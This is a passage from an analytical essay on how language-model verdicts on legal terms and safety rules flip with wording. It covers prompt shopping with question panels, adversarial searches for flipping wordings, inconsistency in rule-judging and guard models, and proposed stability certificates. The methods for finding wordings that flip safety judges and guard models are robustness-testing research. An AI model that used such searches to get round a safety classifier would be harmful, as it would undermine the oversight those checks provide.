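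The vote also reduces the effect of individual odd wordings, provided most wordings agree. Suppose the operator draws the panel at random from a large permitted set. If 90% of that set gets a yes, the chance that the panel's majority is a no is about one in six million. If only 60% gets a yes, the chance is 15%, and two panels drawn independently would have opposite majorities about a quarter of the time. In that case, reusing one panel gives the same answer every time, but the answer depends partly on which panel the operator drew.

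An operator who chooses the panel's wordings instead of drawing them at random has far more influence over the verdict. This allows prompt shopping with a whole panel instead of a single wording. If 13 of 100 permitted wordings get a no, the operator can build a panel from those 13 and 12 of the others. The majority verdict is then no, although 87% of the permitted wordings get a yes. Every question may look neutral, and the mixed answers make the panel look unrigged.

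Fixing the panel before anyone puts the case to the model removes most of this danger, as long as nobody has already tested the panel on similar cases. The panel could be a public random draw from an agreed grammar, or the whole grammar. In both cases, the two sides would then argue about what the grammar contains. Letting the two sides choose the wordings is less fair than it seems, because if each nominates 12 and finds 12 that go its way, a neutral 25th wording decides the case.

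The user still writes the description of the case. "Installing an in-ground trampoline" and "building a retaining wall with a decorative wooden cap around a trampoline" could both describe what Snell did, and the panel doesn't make the model treat them alike. Publishing the panel even helps someone tune the description, because they can reword it and rerun the 25 questions at home until the majority changes. A court could reduce this risk by making both sides agree on the description first.

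A vote also hides disagreement. In Purushothama and colleagues' insurance test, a majority vote over the nine formats would have produced a verdict on all 138 stories, although GPT-4's answers conflicted on 133 of them. Reporting only the winner makes a 13 to 12 vote look the same as a 25 to 0 vote, so the certificate should give the split for every case.

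## Telling an unclear term from an unstable model

A 13 to 12 vote on the trampoline question could mean that the trampoline is a borderline case of landscaping, so neither answer is clearly right. It could also mean that the model is reacting to the form of the questions and would give inconsistent answers on an easy case too. If the case is borderline, someone needs to define the term or decide the case. A better definition of "landscaping" won't fix a model that reacts to form, so that model needs to be fixed or replaced.

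Often both causes contribute to a flip. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% for the trampoline and 95% for planting a hedge. The gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" is then 0.4 for the trampoline and 2.9 for the hedge. Suppose a rewording lowers every gap by 1. The probability of "yes" falls to 35% for the trampoline and 87% for the hedge, so only the trampoline answer flips, although the rewording changed both gaps by the same amount.

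A verdict flips when a change in wording shifts the model's judgment by more than the case's margin, which is its distance from the line between verdicts. Flips will therefore cluster on borderline cases even if the model has a crude bias towards certain phrasings, so that pattern doesn't show that the term's vagueness explains all of them. Testers need to measure the margin and the effect of wording separately.

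### Clear cases as a control

A tester can measure how much wording affects the model's answers by using the same set of wordings on contested cases and on clear ones, such as the hedge and the parked car suggested earlier for checking a search. People should choose the clear cases before the test, because choosing cases on which the model is steady would guarantee that the clear cases look stable. If the model's answers on clear cases change with the wording, the term's vagueness can't be the reason.

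When only the contested cases flip, the probabilities are still informative. A wording that shifts the hedge, the trampoline and the parked car towards "no" by similar amounts is probably triggering a bias. If it shifts the trampoline a lot and the others hardly at all, the cause may be a difference in meaning. For example, "count as" might set a looser test than "is".

The insurance stories show how a question's form can push a model's verdicts. When Purushothama and colleagues changed "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that John is not covered", the share of stories that the instruction-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama called "covered" shifted by 46 percentage points. The stories were the same, so their being borderline can't explain why so many verdicts shifted in one direction. Nearly all the verdicts under the "not covered" version were "not covered", but the model's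 probabilities were still weakly related to human opinion. The format had therefore moved the boundary between verdicts without erasing all of the model's reading of the stories. Under some other negated formats the relation to human opinion was reversed, which suggests a different fault, probably that the model was answering the question as if it had no negation.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes two ways a term can be unclear: ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings, and vagueness, where one meaning has a fuzzy edge. "Harmful" is ambiguous between physical, emotional and reputational harm, while "tall" is vague because no particular height makes someone tall. A tester can check for ambiguity by adding a definition and running the wordings again. Bard's answer in *Snell* depended on the definition. If a model's answers are steady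 under each definition but flip without one, the missing definition explains the flips. If they still flip under each definition, the cause is vagueness or form.

### Comparing the model with human readers

The most direct evidence that a case is borderline is that people disagree about it. Before Purushothama and colleagues tested any models on the insurance stories, other researchers had collected about 30 human judgments per story from native English speakers in the United States, who could answer "yes", "no" or "can't decide". Purushothama and colleagues compared the share of people who said "covered" with

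Δ = P(covered) − P(not covered),

the difference between the model's probabilities for the two answers. In GPT-4's best format, the plain "yes or no?", Δ explained 60% of the variance in human opinion across the stories. The instruction-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 52% in its best format, and none of the other 13 models exceeded 27%.

They also used Δ to predict which answer most people gave. For GPT-4 the prediction was right on 83% of stories, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". The 83% somewhat overstates the accuracy, because they set the cut-off between the two predictions using the same human answers. Purushothama and colleagues argue that an error rate of one in six defeats the purpose of such a tool. They contrast their view with Eric Martínez's, who found that GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78% of questions from decided cases and took this as a sign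 that models can track consensus. The numbers are compatible, and the dispute is over how many errors a court can accept. Missing a majority of 16 to 14 is also a much smaller failure than missing one of 28 to 2, so it matters which predictions were wrong.

GPT-4's probabilities also made opinion look less divided than it was. If they had matched human opinion, everyone would have said "covered" when GPT-4 put all its probability on that answer (Δ = 1), and nobody would have said so when it put all its probability on "not covered" (Δ = −1). The best-fitting line instead predicts that about 83% of people say "covered" at Δ = 1 and about 30% at Δ = −1. A tester therefore can't infer from a model's confidence that a case is clear.

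In the story of the sculptor whose cracked bath leaks paint, only 17% of people said "covered", but GPT-4 gave that answer a probability of at least 85%. This looks like a plain error on a fairly clear case. Part of the error may come from the prompt, which directed GPT-4 to the meaning of "internal source", while many human readers probably considered only that paint isn't water.

Putting the two kinds of evidence together gives a rough diagnosis.

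| Human readers | Model across wordings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Steady, same answer as people | Clear case, read as people read it |
| Agree | Flips | The model is reacting to form |
| Agree | Steady, opposite answer | Stable error |
| Split | Flips | Borderline case, perhaps with an effect of form as well |
| Split | Steady | The model's verdict conceals a real disagreement |

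Thirty readers are too few to tell an even split from a two-thirds majority. If 15 of 30 say "covered", the true share could be anywhere from 31% to 69%. Wording also affects people's answers, so the tester should give readers the same range of wordings the model gets, one per reader.

### Using the whole distribution of replies

Surveys are slow and costly, and some researchers have tried to use a model to estimate how people divide over a term. Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether "vehicle" includes things such as a bus, a bicycle or a skateboard. They ran each prompt 100 times and compared the results with Tobia's survey. They argue that the distribution of replies is more useful evidence than the single reply the model ranks highest. Their example is an ordinance that says "No vehicles in the park". An interpreter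 would surely want to know whether 99% or 1% of residents count a bicycle as a vehicle, and a chatbot's "yes" doesn't show which.

The argument is right about what an interpreter needs, but 100 replies to one prompt don't automatically supply it, because their spread depends on the temperature setting and the prompt. Of the four kinds of prompt that Engel and McAdams tried, the best asked the model to state its belief on a graded scale. They could identify it only by comparing the replies with the survey, and a tester working on a new term would have no survey to compare with.

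Repeated runs are more useful for diagnosis when the tester also varies the wording. As before, let q(w) be the probability that wording w gets a "yes". For a wording drawn at random and run once, the variance of the answer (counting yes as 1 and no as 0) splits into two parts:

average of q(w)(1 − q(w)) + variance of q(w).

The left-hand part is random variation within each wording, and the right-hand part is variation between wordings. Suppose half of all replies about the trampoline are yes. If every wording gets a yes half the time, the left-hand part is 0.25 and the right-hand part is 0. If half the wordings always get a yes and the rest always get a no, the left-hand part is 0 and the right-hand part is 0.25, so the reply depends entirely on the wording. The overall tally is the same in both cases, but only the second shows sensitivity to wording, and neither proves that people are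 divided.

### Comparing several models

If unrelated models all change their answers across paraphrases about the trampoline and none does about the hedge, the trampoline case itself seems a likelier cause than any one model's quirks. But developers train models on overlapping text with similar methods, so the models aren't unrelated and may share quirks.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, measured how alike language models' answers are on another vague legal term, "reasonable". They asked about 25 quantities, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take or how many weeks late a building project can be. About half of the 500 human participants gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal one, while 26 models gave the reasonable amount 20 times each. The models' answers mostly stayed within the range of the human ones but varied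 less. Models occasionally gave a fixed number where people's answers varied, so a panel of models can agree on a question that divides the public. The models' answers also tended to be closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants, though Patel and colleagues treat that result as preliminary.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, had three models and three people rate legal reasoning for qualities such as comprehensiveness. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models agreed with each other at 0.41 and the people at 0.09. Yet each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the average human rating, at 0.16 to 0.33. This is partly because the people barely agreed, which makes their average mostly noise. By the usual formula, even an ideal judge would correlate with it at only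 about 0.5. Still, the agreement among the models is no evidence that they were judging the same qualities as the people.

### Rules written for AI models

Developers face the same problem when models apply their rules. In Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced, a model judges replies against written principles, and those judgments help train the final model. If the judging model interprets a principle unpredictably, the training signal becomes unpredictable too.

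He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 such principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Five open models then judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each. On 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The figure was above 85% for two principles, one about recognising a right to equality and fair treatment and one requiring a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

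A count of conversations with any dissent makes disagreement look large. Suppose a rule were perfectly clear, and each model independently misjudged 13% of conversations. At least one of the five would then dissent in

1 − 0.87⁵ − 0.13⁵ ≈ 50%

of them. Fairly ordinary error rates could thus account for many of the 20 rules. Reaching 85% would take an error rate of about 32% per model, which makes unclear wording a better explanation for the two worst rules. He and colleagues didn't collect human judgments of compliance or paraphrase the rules to test stability, so their data can't separate the causes further.

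Their attempts to reduce the disagreement help more. They wrote twelve interpretive instructions based on the methods lawyers use for statutes, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose, and gave them to the five models for the five most disputed rules. The models disagreed most, or nearly the most, when they had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over a rule about minimising assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule on humanity's benefit. If models agree once they are told how to read a rule, their disagreement probably came from reading it differently. If they still disagree, the rule may be too vague for any method to settle, or the models may be bad at following the instruction.

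He and colleagues also rewrote five rules automatically, keeping versions on which one model gave more consistent verdicts under all twelve instructions. They measured disagreement by entropy,

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of readings that give verdict y. With two possible verdicts, H is 0 when all readings agree and 1 when they split evenly, and an 11 to 1 split scores 0.41. Changing "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" cut the average from 0.413 to 0.033. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning.

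One of the revisions seems to change more than that. The original rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new one forbids it to "promote or condone" them. A literal reader could say that a soup recipe breaks the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but no reader could say that it breaks the new one. Entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027, probably in part because the rule now requires less. He et al. accept that revisions can shift meaning and that consistent verdicts can still differ from what the rule's author wanted.

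### When the surrounding rules change the verdict

A judge model may also read a rule differently when other rules appear beside it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on 500 conversations, using 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's specification for its models. In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 marked this reply as breaking a rule against giving regulated advice when shown that rule without the other content rules, but marked no violation when shown all 57 rules.

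Liao and colleagues score a violation as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0. Breaking any rule breaks the set, so the verdict on the set should equal the highest of the separate verdicts:

Y(set) = max(Y(rule 1), ..., Y(rule K)).

This failed in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of that increase occurs because more rules give more chances for error. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of separate calls, independently each time, two rules produce a false alarm in 4% of conversations and 57 rules in 68%. Comparing verdicts on individual rules gives stronger evidence because errors don't accumulate across rules. Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and the judge was almost always more lenient when it saw the whole set.

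When the models had to give a verdict on each rule and then on the set in the same reply, the verdict on the set almost always matched the verdicts on the rules. So the models were combining their findings correctly, but their readings of the individual rules had changed. Requiring this rule-by-rule list made three models more consistent with their separate verdicts and two less so.

This may be reasonable interpretation rather than instability, even though the text of the rule stayed the same. Lawyers often read a provision in light of the rest of a statute, and a rule about being helpful might fairly soften one about advice. The separate verdicts could also be the mistaken ones, if a judge that sees a single rule finds violations too readily. Liao and colleagues object that the models make these trade-offs without authorisation, and that rules meant to be absolute can weaken as a result.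 A certificate for a rule should therefore state which other rules were in the prompt.

Changing either the judge or the rules helped. Training one model to match its separate verdicts reduced the share of conversations it judged inconsistently from 71% to 38%. With the judge unchanged, two automatically revised rule sets made 18% and 21% of conversations consistent and made 4% inconsistent. Both revisions added explicit priorities and exemptions, which suggests that the original rules partly caused the inconsistency. As with the word "landscaping", both the text and its reader contributed to the problem.

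### Whether a vague term should get a stable answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues dispute the assumption behind all of these repairs, that disagreement is a defect. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one of a term's several legitimate readings, bypassing the debate through which people would normally choose. In their view, the disagreement over "humanity's benefit" shows that reasonable people can differ about it. Agreement among all five of He and colleagues' models might have been worse, because it would have made a contested choice look like the only correct reading.

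Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a similar point about *Snell*. They doubt that the landscaping question has a single right answer, whereas most critics ask whether a chatbot can find the right one. A judge would set out the competing definitions and defend a choice in public, and the losing side could appeal. A chatbot's unqualified "yes" leaves out the alternatives, and would still do so if the chatbot gave the same answer to every paraphrase.

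Their use of the 85% figure is questionable. Disagreement among five models isn't evidence of reasonable disagreement among people unless someone has asked people, and some of it may be ordinary error. Their broader point doesn't depend on that figure, though. GPT-4's probabilities did understate how much readers of the insurance stories disagreed.

The case for a stable answer is that someone has to act on it. An insurer must pay or refuse a claim, and a filter must block a message or let it through. If the outcome depends on phrasing, two people with the same claim can get different treatment for no good reason. He and colleagues accept that lawmakers sometimes have good reasons to leave terms open, but courts have appeals and precedents to keep interpretation in check, and a model applying a rule thousands of times a day usually has nothing similar. Arbel and Hoffman add that people can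 measure a model's uncertainty and choose when to be sceptical. That works only if the measured uncertainty reflects real disagreement, and someone has to check this against human readers for each kind of question.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that models often have to pick one reading to be useful, so the remaining dispute is mainly about who makes the choice and whether anyone can see it. A developer could define "harmful", publish the definition and require consistent verdicts under it. A court needs a consistent yes or no from a model less, because the judge makes the decision anyway and may learn more from hearing that readers disagree.

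### "Unclear" as a third verdict

If a test allows only "yes" and "no", every borderline case must be counted as one or the other. The people who judged the insurance stories could say "can't decide", but the models could not. Adding an "unclear" option removes this difference and changes what counts as a flip. Suppose the tester records "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 70%, "no" when it is below 30%, and "unclear" in between.

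| Probability of "yes" across the wordings | With two verdicts | With three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 95% | Always yes | Always yes |
| 65% to 80% | Always yes | Unclear or yes |
| 45% to 60% | Flips | Always unclear |
| 20% to 80% | Flips | Anything from no to yes |

The case in the third row no longer counts as unstable, which seems right if people are also divided over it. But the second row has a new kind of flip, because a case can now sit near either of two boundaries. A certificate should count moves between "yes" and "no", which reverse the answer, separately from moves into or out of "unclear", which only change how firm it is. The measure Liao and colleagues use counts both alike as inconsistencies.

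Allowing "unclear" as a third verdict can also easily make an unstable model look stable. A model that always answers "unclear" never flips, and widening the middle band to 1%–99% would remove nearly all reversals from any model. The tester should fix the band in advance and report how often the verdict is "unclear" on cases that people find easy. If the model chooses the label itself, the extra option changes the prompt, so earlier results for yes-or-no questions don't apply.

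Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a proposal by Dave Willner for applying content policies, in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the policy. If the verdicts conflict, the case goes to the people who wrote the policy, who can decide it and clarify the text. Because this procedure treats every conflict as a sign of an unclear policy, it would also send them easy cases where the model had only misread a negation. Running the same paraphrases on clear cases would show how often that happens.

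A finding that a term is unclear can decide a court case. US courts commonly read an ambiguous insurance term in the policyholder's favour, and they can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide behaviour. If a model steadily answers "no" to a policyholder's question, the policyholder might therefore only need to find a wording that produces "unclear", rather than one that produces "yes".

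## Reducing flips and stating a claim the evidence supports

When a model's answer depends on how a question is worded, a developer can train the model to answer paraphrases the same way, correct its outputs for the average effect of rewording, or use a set wording that users can't change. Researchers have tested such repairs on samples of rewordings, but none of the studies below searched for a wording that still flips the repaired model's answer.

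### Training a model to answer paraphrases alike

Minjoon Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small open models on multiple-choice questions, with instructions to restate each question, write a paraphrase with the same meaning, and check that they would pick the same option for both. The test used three wordings of each new question: the original, one paraphrase by a Gemini model and one by a Claude model. The same two models also wrote the training paraphrases.

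Choi measured how far accuracy on a question varied across its wordings. After training, the average standard deviation on general knowledge fell from 22 to 16 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. On mathematics it fell from 26 to 20 points, but accuracy also dropped from 74% to 69%. Mistral-7B became slightly less consistent on mathematics.

The Llama result probably overstates the benefit. Choi kept only questions on which the untrained Llama had scored perfectly with some wordings but not with others, so almost any change to that model could have made it look steadier. Choi did not use the other two models to choose the questions, and those models improved much less on general knowledge. The standard deviation fell from 15.8 to 13.8 points for Mistral-7B and from 13.9 to 13.2 for Qwen3-4B.

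Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models without labels, by calculating one target score for each set of paraphrases and moving every paraphrase's score towards it. When the target was the average score, flips became rare partly because the models drifted towards calling everything safe, and accuracy fell. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same danger for yes-or-no questions about medical images, and adds a penalty for wrong answers. A contested term has no agreed right answer, so a developer would have to base that penalty on clear cases, such as the hedge and the parked car.

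Pinneri and Louizos instead lowered the target when a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, and raised it when a few scored much less safe. The share of replies with at least one flip, averaged over three bands of confidence, fell from 45% to 25% for the larger LLaMA Guard and from 28% to 9% for the larger Granite Guardian. Accuracy rose by about two points for both models.

Some of the new consistency may be a mistake. Before training, LLaMA Guard classified "Don't let anyone in" as unsafe and "Prevent any unauthorized access" as safe. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, so both sentences now count as unsafe. If the two differ in meaning, as argued earlier, the training weakened a correct distinction. Any false paraphrase that passes the filter can have this effect.

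They also report that temperature scaling, which here means rescaling a finished model's scores, cut the flip rate among ShieldGemma's ambiguous replies from 50% to 3%. But this rescaling never moves a score across the 0.5 boundary, so it can't change any verdict. It must have changed which replies counted as ambiguous. A certificate should therefore report flips as a share of all wordings drawn, not only of those in a band that the model's own scores define.

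### Why rarer flips survive the training

Training of this kind reduces average disagreement across the paraphrases in the training data. A wording that the paraphraser produces once in 10,000 tries barely affects that average, and one it never produces has no effect. Suppose the verdict flips on the 10% of wordings that use "count as" and on another 0.1% that are casually typed. Training that fixes only the "count as" wordings raises average agreement from 89.9% to 99.9%, but a litigant who knows about the casual wordings can still get a flip on the first attempt.

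Pinneri and Louizos's results with unfamiliar styles fit this account. They tested the trained models on replies rewritten as Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. Training reduced flips for all six models among replies they had confidently classified as unsafe. Among replies confidently classified as safe, it increased flips for three models, from 19% to 27% for the larger Granite Guardian. On ordinary paraphrases, the three larger models flipped on an average of less than 0.1% of confidently safe replies after training. Some of the stylised versions may have changed the meaning, but that wouldn't explain why training increased flips for some models.

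Yu and colleagues point out that most training on paraphrases uses predefined rewordings and doesn't target the wordings that expose errors. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) tried to target such wordings indirectly. They altered the model's internal representation of a request as much as possible while keeping the expected reply about as likely, and trained the model to reply well despite the change. They then tested it on 100 requests, each in eleven wordings. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model rated Llama-3-8B's reply above GPT-4's.

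| Training method | Average wording | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4 | 1.4 | 47.2 |
| Adding paraphrases to the data | 13.8 | 1.8 | 39.8 |
| Matching replies across paraphrases | 11.6 | 3.1 | 37.8 |
| Altering internal representations | 15.5 | 2.0 | 49.8 |

Matching replies across paraphrases improved performance on the worst wording the most but also lowered the average the most, so a gain on one measure is little evidence of a gain on the other. With Fu and Barez's own method, the best and worst wordings still differed by 48 points. These results, like the scores in Cao and colleagues' test, are only indirect evidence about verdicts.

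A developer could search for flips, train the model on them and search again. The certificate should then rely on a searcher that was not used in training, because the training may have removed only the flips that the original searcher can find.

### Correcting the average shift

Zhou and colleagues found that random changes to a prompt often push a model's outputs in a consistent direction. They estimate this shift and subtract it:

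M*(x) = M(x) − b(x),

where M(x) is an output, such as the score for "yes", and b(x) is the predicted shift. The prediction can be a constant or depend on the input. The correction needs access to the weights but no full retraining, and it adds almost nothing to the cost of a query.

The input-dependent version recovered, on average, 20% to 93% of the accuracy lost to format changes, depending on the model. It recovered 51% to 66% of the accuracy lost to typing errors and similar changes. Accuracy on unaltered prompts fell by 3% to 5% with the format correction and by 1% to 16% with the text correction. The researchers could certify 56% of examples against random format changes for Qwen-3-8B, up from 9%, but only 14% against text changes for Olmo-3-7B, also up from 9%.

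All these tests used random changes, and an average correction can leave an unusual wording almost unchanged. Suppose the gap between "yes" and "no" is 0.8 on the reference wording. Of 100 rewordings, 99 lower the gap by 1 and one lowers it by 6, so all of them flip the verdict. The average shift is −1.05. Adding 1.05 back brings the gap to 0.85 on the 99 and to −4.15 on the other. Average agreement rises from 0% to 99%, but the remaining flip is still far from the boundary. A constant correction can also reduce accuracy on unaltered prompts, because it applies to the reference wording of every other case. A case with a gap of −0.5 would now get a "yes".

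### Fixing the question in advance

An operator who always uses the same question removes flips caused by rewording it, but the model remains just as sensitive to wording. As with a published panel, the operator's choice of question and the user's description of the case can still determine the verdict.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) applies the idea to models that grade texts. Its method turns the grading criteria into a fixed specification, makes the model support its scores with evidence from the text, and adjusts the scores to match those of human graders. Agreement with human graders improved in most of the settings tested. Because the method combines three changes, the overall result doesn't show how much fixing the wording contributed.

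*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes having the model paraphrase the user's question and draw on its answers to each version. This helped models use knowledge that a single wording often failed to bring out. But the paraphrases start from the user's wording, so a slanted question can still produce a slanted set. A published panel of questions avoids that problem.

### What to disclose

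Waldon and colleagues argue that judges should not ask chatbots directly what a legal text means. For any use that proves worthwhile, they recommend open models, several models and prompts, independent checks of factual claims, and help from experts such as linguists. The user should report the response to every rephrasing and record the model and its version date, the full exchange, the temperature, how much earlier text the model can take into account, and the maximum reply length, since a tight limit favours shorter answers. For a closed model, the user should also record the date and the interface, although even with these details it may be impossible to question the same model again.

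The closest published precedent for a certificate is the "Judge Card" in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), designed for models that judge whether an AI agent broke a safety policy. The researchers reworded the policy, had three annotators confirm that each rewording kept its meaning, and counted how many more verdicts changed with the rewording than when they reran the same text. This excess averaged 1.1% to 7.6% for four small models, and there was none for a larger one, GPT-5.6-sol. For DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy produced an excess of 9.1%.

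Their results suggest several things a certificate should report. Reruns of identical text on GPT-5.4-mini disagreed 6.8% of the time, even at temperature zero, so a tester has to measure that variation first. Gemini-3-Flash often returned replies that a program couldn't read. Its excess was 7.6% when those replies were excluded and 26.6% when each counted as a flip, so the certificate should state how they were counted. Of the four small models, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess under one policy and the highest under another, so a certificate for one policy doesn't apply to another.

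The card's overall score is less useful than the separate figures. GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.54 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.70, although GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess flips. It lost points only for the share of its flips that fell on clear cases, and some of those flips would have happened on a rerun anyway.

Fixing the permitted set before testing is hard to enforce, because anyone can query a released model in private and then register whatever worked. In ordinary research, scientists register their plans before the data exist. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the method and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this on two questions with known answers, which were how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI and how often people ate less on the second of two arbitrary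 days. Set-ups that had produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next in 74% of cases for the first question and 73% for the second.

The figure for the diet question may be largely due to chance. Thomas and colleagues counted 53 or more answers of "second day" out of 100 as a false result, and a fair coin gives 53 or more heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. If the models' answers varied like coin tosses, about 69% of the false results would disappear on the next model even if the method offered no protection.

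A certificate describes one model, so its author can't wait and test the claim on the next model. The author can register a program that generates the wordings and let a later public lottery draw set its random seed. This prevents anyone from picking a lucky sample, but not from privately trying several programs and registering the one with the most favorable result. The best check on that is to have people who want opposite verdicts run their own searches, with equal budgets and every query logged.

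### The objection that someone still chooses

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that judges still have discretion over the choice of model, prompt and context, and they expect "LLM-shopping" to follow dictionary shopping. If every judge used the same model and prompt, rulings might become more consistent, but the discretion would then lie with the people who agreed on the prompt and the developers who designed the model.

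They add that no data can settle which context is relevant. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a US Supreme Court case on job discrimination "because of" sex, justices who all claimed to follow the text's ordinary meaning disagreed about whether attitudes in 1964 helped explain that meaning. Mentioning those attitudes in a prompt would favor one side of that dispute.

Disclosure answers part of this objection. If both sides can see every query, a judge can't quietly discard the inconvenient ones. Discretion over the wording matters less when a serious search finds that every permitted choice leads to the same verdict. But disclosure can't show that the permitted set includes the right context, or that a court should give the model's reading any weight.

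Pruss and Allen would accept a model's account of "vehicle" as flawed evidence, but would never let it decide whether a parent with a pushchair broke a rule against vehicles in the park. A model's verdict on whether a case falls under a term is very close to that decision. Pruss and Allen also worry that such methods look more scientific than they are, and a precise confidence interval could add to that impression. A certificate should therefore make its claim about the model's answers.

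### A complete certificate

In an invented example, a housing association lets residents use only "quiet tools" after 9 p.m. and wants to know whether a model counts a hand-cranked coffee grinder as one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference wording | Is a hand-cranked coffee grinder a "quiet tool"? Answer yes or no. |
| Reference verdict | Yes, in 50 of 50 runs |
| Model and settings | Open model, version 3.1, with a checksum that identifies its files; temperature 0; replies of up to 300 tokens; a new chat for each query; no rule in the prompt except the one on quiet tools |
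| Verdict rule | The last "yes" or "no" in the reply, reversed if the question is negated; a reply with neither counts as a flip |
| Permitted set | Single English questions of up to 40 words that have the same truth conditions as the reference wording and add no facts |
| Sampling distribution | A published program picks at random from 40 sentence patterns, 50 descriptions of the grinder, 20 answer instructions and 1,000 variations in spelling and punctuation, all equally likely within each group |
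| Sample result | 0 flips in 600 independent draws; flip rate between 0% and 0.5% (95% confidence, one-sided) |
| Search towards "no" | A neighbour's expert used 5,000 queries and found 9 possible flips, the first at query 730 |
| Search towards "yes" | A resident's expert used 5,000 queries and raised the probability of "yes" from 93% to 99%; the reference verdict was already yes, so no flip was possible |
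| Clear cases | With 5,000 queries each, the experts found no "no" for a pencil and no "yes" for a petrol chainsaw |
| Human check of flips | Three raters, who did not know the verdicts, read the 9 wordings mixed with 27 others and unanimously accepted 6 of the 9; 5 of those 6 use sentence patterns that the program lacks |
| Human readers | Of 30 residents, who each saw one permitted wording, 19 said yes and 11 said no |
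| Dates | Plan filed 2 November 2026; tests ended 20 November 2026; expires 20 May 2027, or at once if the model, settings or rule change |

This evidence supports the following claim: "With 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of the wordings the published program draws get a yes from this model. The verdict is not stable over the whole permitted set, because six permitted wordings get a no." An open model's files don't change, but its certificate still needs an expiry date because search methods improve. A hosted model's certificate should lapse whenever the provider updates the model.

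The same data might tempt someone to make three stronger claims.

**"The model says yes however you ask."** The six accepted flips disprove this, and a search that found none wouldn't have proved it.

The evidence does not support the claim "At most one resident in 200 will get a no", because the 0.5% limit applies only to the program's wordings, and residents may write quite differently. A neighbour who has read the certificate can also copy one of the six flips and get a "no" at once. Even a random sample of residents' real questions would not cover that neighbour.

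**"A hand-cranked coffee grinder is a quiet tool."** The 600 draws compare the model's answers only with its own reference verdict. Eleven of the 30 residents disagreed with that verdict. With so small a sample, the true share who would say yes could be anywhere from 44% to 80%, and the association still has to decide what its rule means.
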